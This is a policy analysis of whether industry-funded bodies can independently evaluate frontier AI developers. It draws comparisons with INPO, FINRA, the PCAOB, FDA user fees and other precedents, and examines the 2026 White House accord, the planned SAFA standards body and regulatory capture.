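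Like the tobacco council, the AI Safety Fund gives company money to outside scientists through an advisory committee. Unlike the council, it funds research on the question that might embarrass its funders, through grants for tests of dangerous abilities. The topics of its grants are a better indication of whether that continues than the scientists' credentials.

### The nuclear operators' institute

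American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They fund it and their executives govern it, so it fails the same tests of independence as the Forum. Its inspections are nonetheless demanding. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends around two weeks at each plant, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. Chief executives learn the grades at a meeting with their peers, and by most accounts they all want to avoid a poor grade such as a 4.

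The first reason for this strictness was that the operators believed another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, which is why Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, the operators had seen the regulator hold up new operating licences, and owners of similar reactors had to shut them down for changes.

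INPO also drew authority from two outside organizations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, could close a plant, and the plants' mutual insurer considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. The insurer also required INPO membership, so a utility that disliked INPO's inspectors could not easily leave. For most of INPO's early history, its members were local monopolies, which could admit a weakness to one another without losing customers.

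At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure seems to have worked much better once a public regulator had stopped the plant from earning money. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's association, criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's directors and blamed senior management, and the two top executives left in 1988.

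Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became far less common in the two decades after INPO's founding. Nobody can say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same period. INPO's reports are confidential, so someone who lives near a plant cannot look up its grade. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold the reports it held from a campaign group. The secrecy may make operators more candid with INPO's inspectors, but it means that INPO gives assurance to the industry and the regulator, while the public has to rely on the NRC.

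| | Tobacco council | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Research grants | Inspecting members' plants | Guidance, research and information sharing |
| Effect of strict findings on members | Lower demand for the product | Lower risk of an accident that could close them all | Lower risk of accidents, but slower releases |
| Public authority behind it | None with real power over cigarettes | A regulator that can shut plants | Some new state and EU rules, but no licensing |
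| Cost of leaving | Low | Trouble getting insurance | Low after the first three years |
| What the public sees | Published studies | No grades | Guidance, but no assessments of members |

Frontier developers share some of the conditions that made INPO strict. Their technology could cause a disaster, and a disaster at one developer would hurt the others. But they compete for the same customers, no American agency licenses their models, and a developer can leave the Forum without losing its insurance. An INPO for AI with inspections but no regulator behind it would probably resemble INPO at Peach Bottom before 1987 more than after. Proposals for a body modelled on FINRA, which polices American brokers, try to supply the missing public authority.

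### Partnership on AI

Companies can also share control with outsiders, as they do in Partnership on AI. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and Apple joined soon after. Unlike the Forum, it is a 501(c)(3) charity, and it brought in universities, campaign groups and news organisations as partners. Companies and foundations both fund it. The board it announced in January 2017 had roughly equal numbers of company representatives and independent directors, including people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of California, Berkeley.

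This mixture gave the Partnership more freedom to criticise. In 2019 it published a report on software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and concluded that such tools were unfit for deciding whom to detain. This conclusion was easy for the founding companies to accept, since the best-known tools came from other organisations.

An organization can hold a board seat and still have little influence, however. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in 2020, saying that civil society's role there was shrinking and that it had found no sign of the Partnership changing how its corporate members behaved. Access Now had its own agenda, including a ban on facial recognition that the Partnership would not back, but it had seen the Partnership's work first-hand as a member.

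The label "independent" can quickly go out of date. One of the independent directors on the 2017 board was Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit laboratory. OpenAI is now one of the largest developers, and Amodei runs another. An organisation that reserves seats for outsiders needs to reassess their independence whenever the person in a seat, or that person's employer, changes.

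The Partnership is better placed than the Forum to say what a broad group of people considers good practice, because companies do not hold all its seats. But it does not inspect developers and relies on voluntary participation, so it has little leverage over a company that ignores it.

### The White House accord

The most prominent recent promise of independent checks is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

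Each company promised four layers of control, whose wording Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
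3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else and oversees the repairs.

The company picks the auditor. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord gives the government no part in selecting or approving one. The accord also sets no qualifications, independence standards or testing methods. It doesn't define "independent" for the board committee, whose members would owe their duties to the company whose controls they oversee. Since the accord allows either an auditor or an evaluator, OpenAI could perhaps name one of its November assessors, and Anthropic could name Accenture. But none of OpenAI's four November projects covers all of the controls in the first layer.

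A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the accord, and no agency supervises compliance. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that falsely claimed in public to have had an independent audit might still face a case under consumer protection law, but only for the false claim. It could avoid that by saying nothing, since PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the companies do not have to publish the results.

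Some of the critics are auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms, but the wording of the promise does leave this gap. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that clear rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, less thorough competitors. Credit rating agencies faced the same kind of competition before 2008.

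The signatories agreed to some deadlines for the accord when they met administration officials on 3 December. According to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December. The signatories also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will aim to meet by the same date. These deadlines make it easier to notice a broken promise. But a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will check, so it could write standards that it already knows it meets.

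The signatories also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to the text quoted in Channel NewsAsia's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. This makes them a kind of association, without a staff, a charter or any members from outside the industry. The same companies will help to write the standards, choose who checks them and receive the results. They could still write strong standards, and the administration could press them to do so. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in time, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". If Congress took that up, the threat of a real regulator might put some of the pressure on the signatories that the NRC put on INPO's members.

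### Work that does not require independence

An industry association can still do several jobs better than an independent body, including sharing information about security flaws. Developers learn of new ways to get around a model's safeguards from their own logs, often before anyone else does, and they all benefit from telling each other quickly. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company is more likely to report an embarrassing flaw to a closed group that faces the same attacks than to an evaluator that might publish it. The other members can test the information on their own models, so they rely less on the reporting company's word.

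The same holds for technical methods. The Forum's report on assessments explains that another team's tests are hard to repeat because the assessor needs nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and small changes in any of them can alter the result. People who run such tests every week are well placed to give this advice, and an evaluator with no ties to the industry can use it after checking that it works. The risk of bias is greater when the guidance covers whether a company has to run a test, or how bad a result must be before the company delays a release, than when it covers how to run the test.

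An association can also pay for research and training that no single developer would fund because its rivals would benefit too. For example, it could train evaluators, since qualified ones are in short supply. The AI Safety Fund would be better protected against the tobacco council's failing if outsiders chose the research topics as well as the recipients, and if every grantee could publish without the members' approval. The members could still advise on which experiments are technically feasible, since most outsiders lack that knowledge.

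## Whether industry money can pay for an independent body

A developer that gives money to the AI Safety Fund or the Frontier Model Forum can stop giving, and its staff help run the organisation that spends the money. Industry money can work differently. Drug companies pay much of the cost of the government scientists who review their drugs, and American brokers fund a body that can bar them from the industry.

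A company's money gives it little power over its examiner if four conditions hold:

1. The company has to pay.
2. Someone else sets the amount.
3. The company does not choose the examiner.
4. The company cannot withdraw or reduce the money after a bad finding.

A levy, which is a compulsory fee set by law or by a public authority, meets the first two conditions by definition. The best argument for levies is that people already accept something similar in taxes, and don't think a judge favours a company because its taxes help to pay her salary. The company cannot pay less when it loses or take its next case to a friendlier judge.

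The best argument against levies is that a body funded by one may depend on a single industry for nearly all its income, whereas taxes come from everybody. That gives the companies that pay the levy a strong reason to lobby over the body's budget and rules. The four conditions restrain a single company more effectively than a whole industry acting together.

Five existing bodies run wholly or partly on industry money, and they meet the conditions to different degrees.

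| Body | Must companies pay? | Who sets the amount? | Who chooses the examiners? | Can payers withdraw after a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Yes | The board, with the SEC's approval | The board | No |
| Food and Drug Administration (drug review) | Yes, if they want approval | Congress and the agency, after talks with industry | The agency | No, but the fee law expires every five years |
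| Health Effects Institute | No | The institute and its sponsors | Its scientific committees | Yes, in later years |
| FINRA | Yes, if they deal with the public | FINRA, under SEC supervision | FINRA | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board | No | Meta | The board and its trustees | Only money not yet in the trust |

### Accounting support fees

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit publicly traded companies. The PCAOB draws up a budget each year, the SEC approves it, and the PCAOB divides most of the cost among those companies in proportion to their market value. If it needed $350 million from them, a company with 0.1% of their combined value would owe $350,000. Brokers pay a smaller share. Kalkar and colleagues note that a company that refuses to pay faces legal action.

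This arrangement meets all four conditions. It also separates the payers from those inspected, because companies fund the PCAOB and it inspects their auditors. There is some evidence that the inspections work. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, including some from countries whose governments had blocked the PCAOB from inspecting local auditors. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

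The levy does not pay for audits. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but Congress added an inspector to oversee them. A similar levy on AI developers could fund an inspector of evaluators. That would cost much less than funding every evaluation, but developers would still choose their evaluators.

Although the PCAOB is independent of companies, it depends on politicians. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and can dismiss them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the final law left the PCAOB in place.

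A levy does not prevent personal ties either. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB, and some of its partners used these contacts to get confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### Drug review and user fees

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee when they ask it to approve a new drug. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee was more than $4 million for an application with clinical data. Companies also pay yearly fees for drugs already on the market. The FDA spends the money mainly on reviewers, and it keeps the application fee whether or not it approves the drug. In recent years, industry fees have covered about two thirds of what it spends on regulating human drugs.

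No company can use its fee to bargain over its own drug, but the industry as a whole has a regular opportunity to influence how the FDA works. The law that authorises the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over the amounts and over performance goals, which are mostly deadlines for reviews. If Congress let the law lapse, the FDA would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers.

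Those deadlines may have affected safety. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. This suggests that reviewers hurried to finish on time. FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the same journal.

However, Ernst Berndt and colleagues found in 2005 that the fees had sped up approvals without a detectable rise in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. Faster approval also helps patients who need a new drug, so a fair assessment has to count lives saved as well as lives lost.

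Withdrawals are too rare to show reliably whether the fees made them more common. Suppose 3% of new drugs are eventually withdrawn, which is nine of the 300 approved in roughly a decade. If the fees had raised the rate to 4%, there would be twelve withdrawals, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. A study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that the fees had none.

Carpenter's result, if it is right, is about deadlines more than money. Congress could have imposed the same deadlines on a fully taxpayer-funded FDA, but the fees gave drug companies a say in setting them. Developers that pay a levy for AI evaluation should have no similar say over how much time evaluators get.

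### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, funds research on air pollution. Its core money comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. It fails the first condition, because carmakers are not legally obliged to support it, but its record is good. One committee of scientists chooses the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results. Kalkar and colleagues explain that both committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

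The best-known test of the institute's independence came in the 1990s, when industry groups attacked research from Harvard and the American Cancer Society linking fine particles in the air to earlier death. The institute had outside scientists reanalyse the original data. They reported in 2000 that the main findings held up, which strengthened the case for rules that the institute's industrial sponsors had reason to dislike.

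Having two sponsors with opposed interests probably gave the institute's independence some of the protection that compulsion provides elsewhere. A study that pleased carmakers would have been useless to them if the EPA rejected it, so each side needed researchers the other would believe. An AI fund could copy this arrangement if developers shared the cost with a government or with insurers who would lose money in an accident. The arrangement would fail if the government came to want the same answers as the developers. The institute also studies pollution in general rather than passing or failing one company's product, so its sponsors have less reason to press for a particular result.

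### FINRA

A self-regulatory organisation makes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, usually under a public regulator. The American model that people usually propose for AI is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and working under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

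Nearly every firm that trades shares for the American public has to join FINRA and pay it fees, which depend partly on the firm's revenue and number of registered staff. FINRA examines its members and can fine or expel them, but most of its rule changes need the SEC's approval, and members can appeal its penalties to the SEC. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body with the power to close a business seems to need a public body to oversee it.

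FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board moves away from the public's priorities even though the official seat count stays the same.

FINRA's record is mixed. A committee of its board concluded in 2009 that its examiners had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud. But the SEC had also received warnings about Stanford, and failed to stop Bernard Madoff despite repeated tips, so FINRA's failures do not show that industry money was to blame.

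The small number of AI developers is a bigger obstacle to copying FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and could lose almost any one of them with little effect on its budget. If five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would supply 20% of its funding. A law that stopped developers from leaving would therefore matter even more for AI than it does for brokers.

### The Oversight Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

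Meta has no legal duty to fund its Oversight Board, which rules on the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, so it put the money in an irrevocable trust. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the trust's legal entity, rather than Meta, holds the contracts with the Oversight Board's members. Trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone ends a member's contract. Meta cannot dismiss a member who rules against it or take back money already in the trust.

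Meta can still decide not to add money to the Oversight Board's trust. Suppose the trust holds enough for five years. Members have little reason to worry about Meta's reaction in the first year or two, but by the fifth they are much like a contractor waiting for a renewal. Meta announced additional funding in May 2026, so the board has survived so far. A safer design would require the company to top up the trust every year so that it always held five years' costs. A decision to stop paying would then take five years to have its full effect.

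The Oversight Board has reversed Meta in most of its published cases, which suggests that the trust protects the Board members' judgement reasonably well. The trust protects their influence much less, since Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later complained that the company had announced the changes "hastily".

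Meta's trust holds money to pay outsiders who judge the company's decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust instead holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors, with the number rising over time to a majority. In 2023, Anthropic said that trustees would own no Anthropic shares they could profit from and would choose their own successors. It also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

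The trustees do not test models or publish findings, and the directors they elect owe duties to Anthropic. The trust could make oversight more effective, because directors who do not answer only to investors may be more willing to delay a product after a bad report. But the trust is part of how Anthropic governs itself, and its existence is not evidence that outsiders have examined the company.

Trustees may also have personal ties to the company, even if they own no shares. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. By September he was representing Anthropic at a meeting with King Charles, and The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes him as the company's head of global affairs. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but outsiders would not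 have to wonder about this if trustees were barred from working for the company for a few years after their terms end.

### Pooled funds for AI evaluation

Kalkar and colleagues published the fullest plan for an AI levy in November 2026. They want a law that makes developers pay evaluation fees in advance to a fund administrator. A designation body, which could belong to a government agency or stand alone, would decide which evaluators qualify. The administrator would be part of that body but have its own governors, who could not be developers or evaluators.

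Qualified evaluators would submit plans that set out what they would test and what evidence they need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject any technically inadequate plan and compare prices only among the rest. The developer could object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a particular skill, but it could not pick another. The administrator would not see the findings. It would pay the evaluator after each stage of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

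The plan also sets aside money to repeat evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto the repeats. Like the backchecks on pollution auditors in Gujarat, the repeats would discourage flattering reports, and they may be the most valuable part of the plan.

Evaluators under this system would still have to please the administrator, which would control most of the available work, so the administrator's own independence would be critical. Developers could try to influence the administrator over many years, which might lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Fees that rise with the complexity of the work would also give each developer a reason to argue that its model needs less testing. Legislators would also have to create the fund, and none of the state laws passed in 2026 does so.

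Developers could set up a weaker version without a law. Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common AI Assessment Fund. A company with $60 billion of such spending would pay $30 million a year. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and would rotate them after a set period with one company.

A formula is better than a yearly negotiation because nobody can cut the payment in response to a particular report. But membership would be voluntary, so a developer could leave. Capital spending is also an awkward measure, because a developer that builds its own data centres would pay far more than an equally capable one that rents its computing.

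Koivula and Tlaie wanted an independent non-profit to administer the fund, citing the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent. When Meridian closed, the AI Safety Fund passed to the developers' association. An independent administrator therefore needs a successor, named in advance, that the payers do not control.

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, would instead restrict what industry money can pay for. They divide the work into writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", building shared testing tools, and running evaluations. AI companies could not fund the specifications but would pay for the tools, which any evaluator could use. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing a body such as RAND, which has experience of classified research, with a civil rights group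 such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

This division is attractive because writing rules costs little compared with testing models. A foundation or a government could plausibly pay a few dozen experts to write specifications, but might be unable to afford the computing for large-scale tests. The division also deals with the problem with pooling when all the developers want the same lenient rule, because none of their money would reach the people who write it.

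However, companies can influence what evaluators find through the testing tools they pay for. If they pay for excellent tools to measure cyberattacks but spend very little on tools to measure whether models deceive their users, evaluators will find more of the first problem than the second. The tobacco companies' research council similarly influenced science through its choice of subjects. The specifications would have to determine which tools the companies pay for.

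Nguyen and colleagues also want each developer to commit to funding and access together for several years, including access to models it uses only internally. A developer could then not keep funding the evaluators while quietly denying them access. This would extend the fourth condition from money to access, and any levy for AI should include the same commitment.

### Insurance in place of hired auditors

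Another approach is to give the examiner a financial stake in its judgement, as the compulsory liability insurance that LawAI favours would do. A developer would still choose its insurer and pay the premium. But an insurer that won business by setting the premium too low would have to pay for the accidents, whereas an auditor who gave a client too favourable a report might never pay anything.

Insurers can also have better reasons than their customers to invest in safety. A second LawAI essay gives the example of a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant, which also protects the neighbours. The homeowner gets no reward for protecting the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street does.

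Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory public version, in which developers above a certain level of computing power would pay a fee for each training run. The fee would reflect risk, and Trout recommends basing it on the computing power used, which would make it simple to calculate and hard to negotiate. But if computing power alone decided the fee, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for a run of the same size.

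The main difficulty with private insurance is that the worst accidents would do more damage than any policy covers. Suppose an accident would do $500 billion of damage and the policy covers $10 billion. A safety measure that cuts the yearly chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $500 million a year to the public but only $10 million a year to the insurer. The insurer will therefore demand precautions against ordinary losses but too few against catastrophe, the risk that most concerns people who want frontier models evaluated.

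Insurers may not want the business either. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought official permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist, so they cannot price the risk. It adds that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. The CSIS paper is mostly about businesses that use AI, but an insurer would find a frontier developer at least as hard to assess.

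An insurer would still need technical evaluators to assess a developer, but they would work for the insurer rather than the developer. The insurer is probably a better employer, because it wants to know about faults before it sets a price. But it has no obvious reason to publish what it learns, so the public might see only that the developer was insured.

### The Hassabis proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called on 14 July 2026 for an American standards body modelled on FINRA. Under his plan, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to go through it before releasing a model in the United States.

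The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* quotes Hassabis as writing that the money would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. He wanted the board to include independent experts and people from the open-source AI community, whose models anyone can download and change.

Other developers liked the general idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported two days later that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted outside testing and a body able to limit access to systems it judged too dangerous. The White House considered a draft order for a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, but the order didn't win enough support inside the administration, and the companies went ahead without it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with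 Anthropic and Google on a body based on the proposal.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to start an AI safety group without government oversight. The group's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said what SAFA could do to a developer that broke the rules.

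This plan differs from the July proposal in the respects that matter most for independence.

| Condition | Hassabis's proposal, once compulsory | SAFA, as planned in September |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must pay | Probably, if they want to release models in the US | No |
| Someone else sets the amount | Not settled | Not settled; no public authority would approve it |
| Companies do not choose the examiner | Yes, if the body does the testing or assigns it | Doubtful; it would certify auditors, whom developers might then hire |
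| Companies cannot withdraw after a bad finding | Yes, if the law makes participation a condition of release | No |

The companies could improve the September plan by signing a contract, for example one that commits several years' funding to a trust in advance. This would make it harder for a company to leave after a bad finding. The contract could not bind a developer that refused to join, and it would not give the body a public regulator to approve its rules.

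The search for leaders also raised questions about personal ties. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's story, names Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, among the people the working group had discussed. Two possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached some of those on the list. Both scientists know the field well, but Barnes would advise a body that might certify METR, and Christiano helps govern the nonprofit behind one of the developers.

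Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. American law lets competitors write technical standards together in many circumstances, but it forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to hold back models until a joint body approves them could be one, and good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding and argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe structures. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger and said that the association should take that argument to Congress.

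FINRA has much less of this trouble because Congress authorised the system and the SEC supervises it. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption that would let developers coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He warned that it could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep rivals out.

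Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, put the complaint more bluntly on 13 September, when he accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His company competes with them, so he has an interest in the argument, but safety standards can put smaller companies at a disadvantage. If meeting SAFA's standards cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue, and a company with $200 million would spend 10%. SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier models. 李 reports that the working group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, though their models could come under the standards later. They would avoid the early costs but might later have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

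Gomez objects to who writes the rules, not to having common standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Cohere signed a declaration, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and six governments, promising to develop and follow common technical standards. Giving smaller developers seats on SAFA's board would answer much of his complaint, but it wouldn't make the body more independent of developers as a group, since small ones may want light obligations as much as large ones do. To be independent of them, the body would need a board majority from outside the industry and a public authority with the power to reject its rules. Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and replace voluntary industry standards with binding international rules, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

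The three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but no launch had been confirmed by early December. Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted the original body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). In August he gave up running Google's AI work to become DeepMind's chair, and he has said he will spend more time on policy. On 4 December he backed a set of AI principles that King Charles launched at Buckingham Palace with the support of several developers. The National reports that the principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system.

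## Governments and intergovernmental bodies

A developer can decline to join SAFA or to hire an evaluator, but it cannot opt out of the law. A public body with the legal power can demand documents, interviews and access to models, and punish developers that refuse. It can also be funded by taxes, so that no developer pays its staff. It answers to the public because legislators, courts and state auditors can make it explain its actions.

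Few of the public bodies that test frontier models have all of this. The British and American bodies are funded by taxes but cannot compel a developer to do anything. Even a body with strong legal powers depends on developers for technical information and on politicians for its budget and leadership. A developer that cannot influence the body directly may therefore be able to influence it through the minister in charge.

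### Regulatory capture

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A government can do things for companies that they cannot do alone, such as keeping out new competitors. Economists had previously tended to explain regulation as a way to protect the public from monopolies and other market failures.

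Companies often win fights over rules because their interests are concentrated. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $3 a year and brings five companies $40 million each. The public loses $300 million and the companies gain $200 million, but hardly anyone will spend a day fighting over $3, while each company could profitably spend millions on lobbyists.

In one test of his theory, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits to hold back a competitor, and farmers with trucks wanted high ones. Stigler found higher limits in states where farmers had more trucks. This fits his theory, but legislators in those states may simply have been responding to what local people needed.

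Scholars now use "capture" more broadly than Stigler did, to include cases where companies obtain weak rules or none at all. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as policy that works against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Successful lobbying for a good rule is therefore not capture. Capture is hard to prove under this definition because people disagree about what the public interest requires.

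*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists several features of AI that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, whose income AI threatens, could also capture a central regulator. It treats this as a reason not to have one. But private evaluators whom developers choose and pay face more direct pressure, so the argument does not show that they would be more independent.

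Lobbying is the most visible channel of influence. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them.

Staff also move between government and industry, which brings in people who know the technology but gives officials a reason to stay on good terms with future employers. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, was head of AI safety at the US government's testing centre in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. By late September he was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Such experts are scarce, so restricting the jobs they can take after leaving government is probably more practical than restricting recruitment from industry.

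Regulators' reliance on industry information is harder to avoid. The law professor Wendy Wagner calls it "information capture" when companies gain control by submitting more technical material than anyone else can answer. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law.

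Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the common assumption that public comments alone lead to information capture. But developers have little advantage in public comments, where anyone can cite a published paper. Their knowledge of their own unreleased models is more valuable, and they can share it in a private meeting without citing anything. The study also measured only what people submitted, so it doesn't show how regulators used the comments. The earlier research it reviews is divided, with some studies finding that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules and others finding only weak links between comments and outcomes.

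### What AI policy experts said about capture

Wei and colleagues tried to find out which channels matter most in American AI policy. Wei, then a fellow at the research organisation RAND, conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers, with a few from Britain and the EU. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table shows the channels they identified most often.

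| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby and take part in policymaking directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Policymakers defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
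| Media capture | Companies influence press coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about the extent of its influence. They mostly feared weak regulation or none, rather than the strict rules against new competitors that Stigler's theory predicts. One described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold for the strictest duties.

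The figures count the interviews that mentioned a channel and don't measure how well it works. Wei showed the interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which were relevant, and this may have prompted some answers. Excluding developers' staff made the conversations less guarded but left out the people who know most about what the companies do. The study's most lasting finding may be that the interviewees named 14 goals for regulating AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven, so the interviewees would often disagree about whether a policy was a case of capture.

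The interviews also predate the second Trump administration. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a much darker view of the current situation in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describing government complicity and a growing threat to the rule of law. Wei and colleagues had warned that accusations of capture can be premature while the rules are still under debate.

### The British, American and European bodies

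The UK AI Security Institute, the US centre and the EU AI Office do related work but have very different powers. The US centre, called CAISI in earlier sections, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

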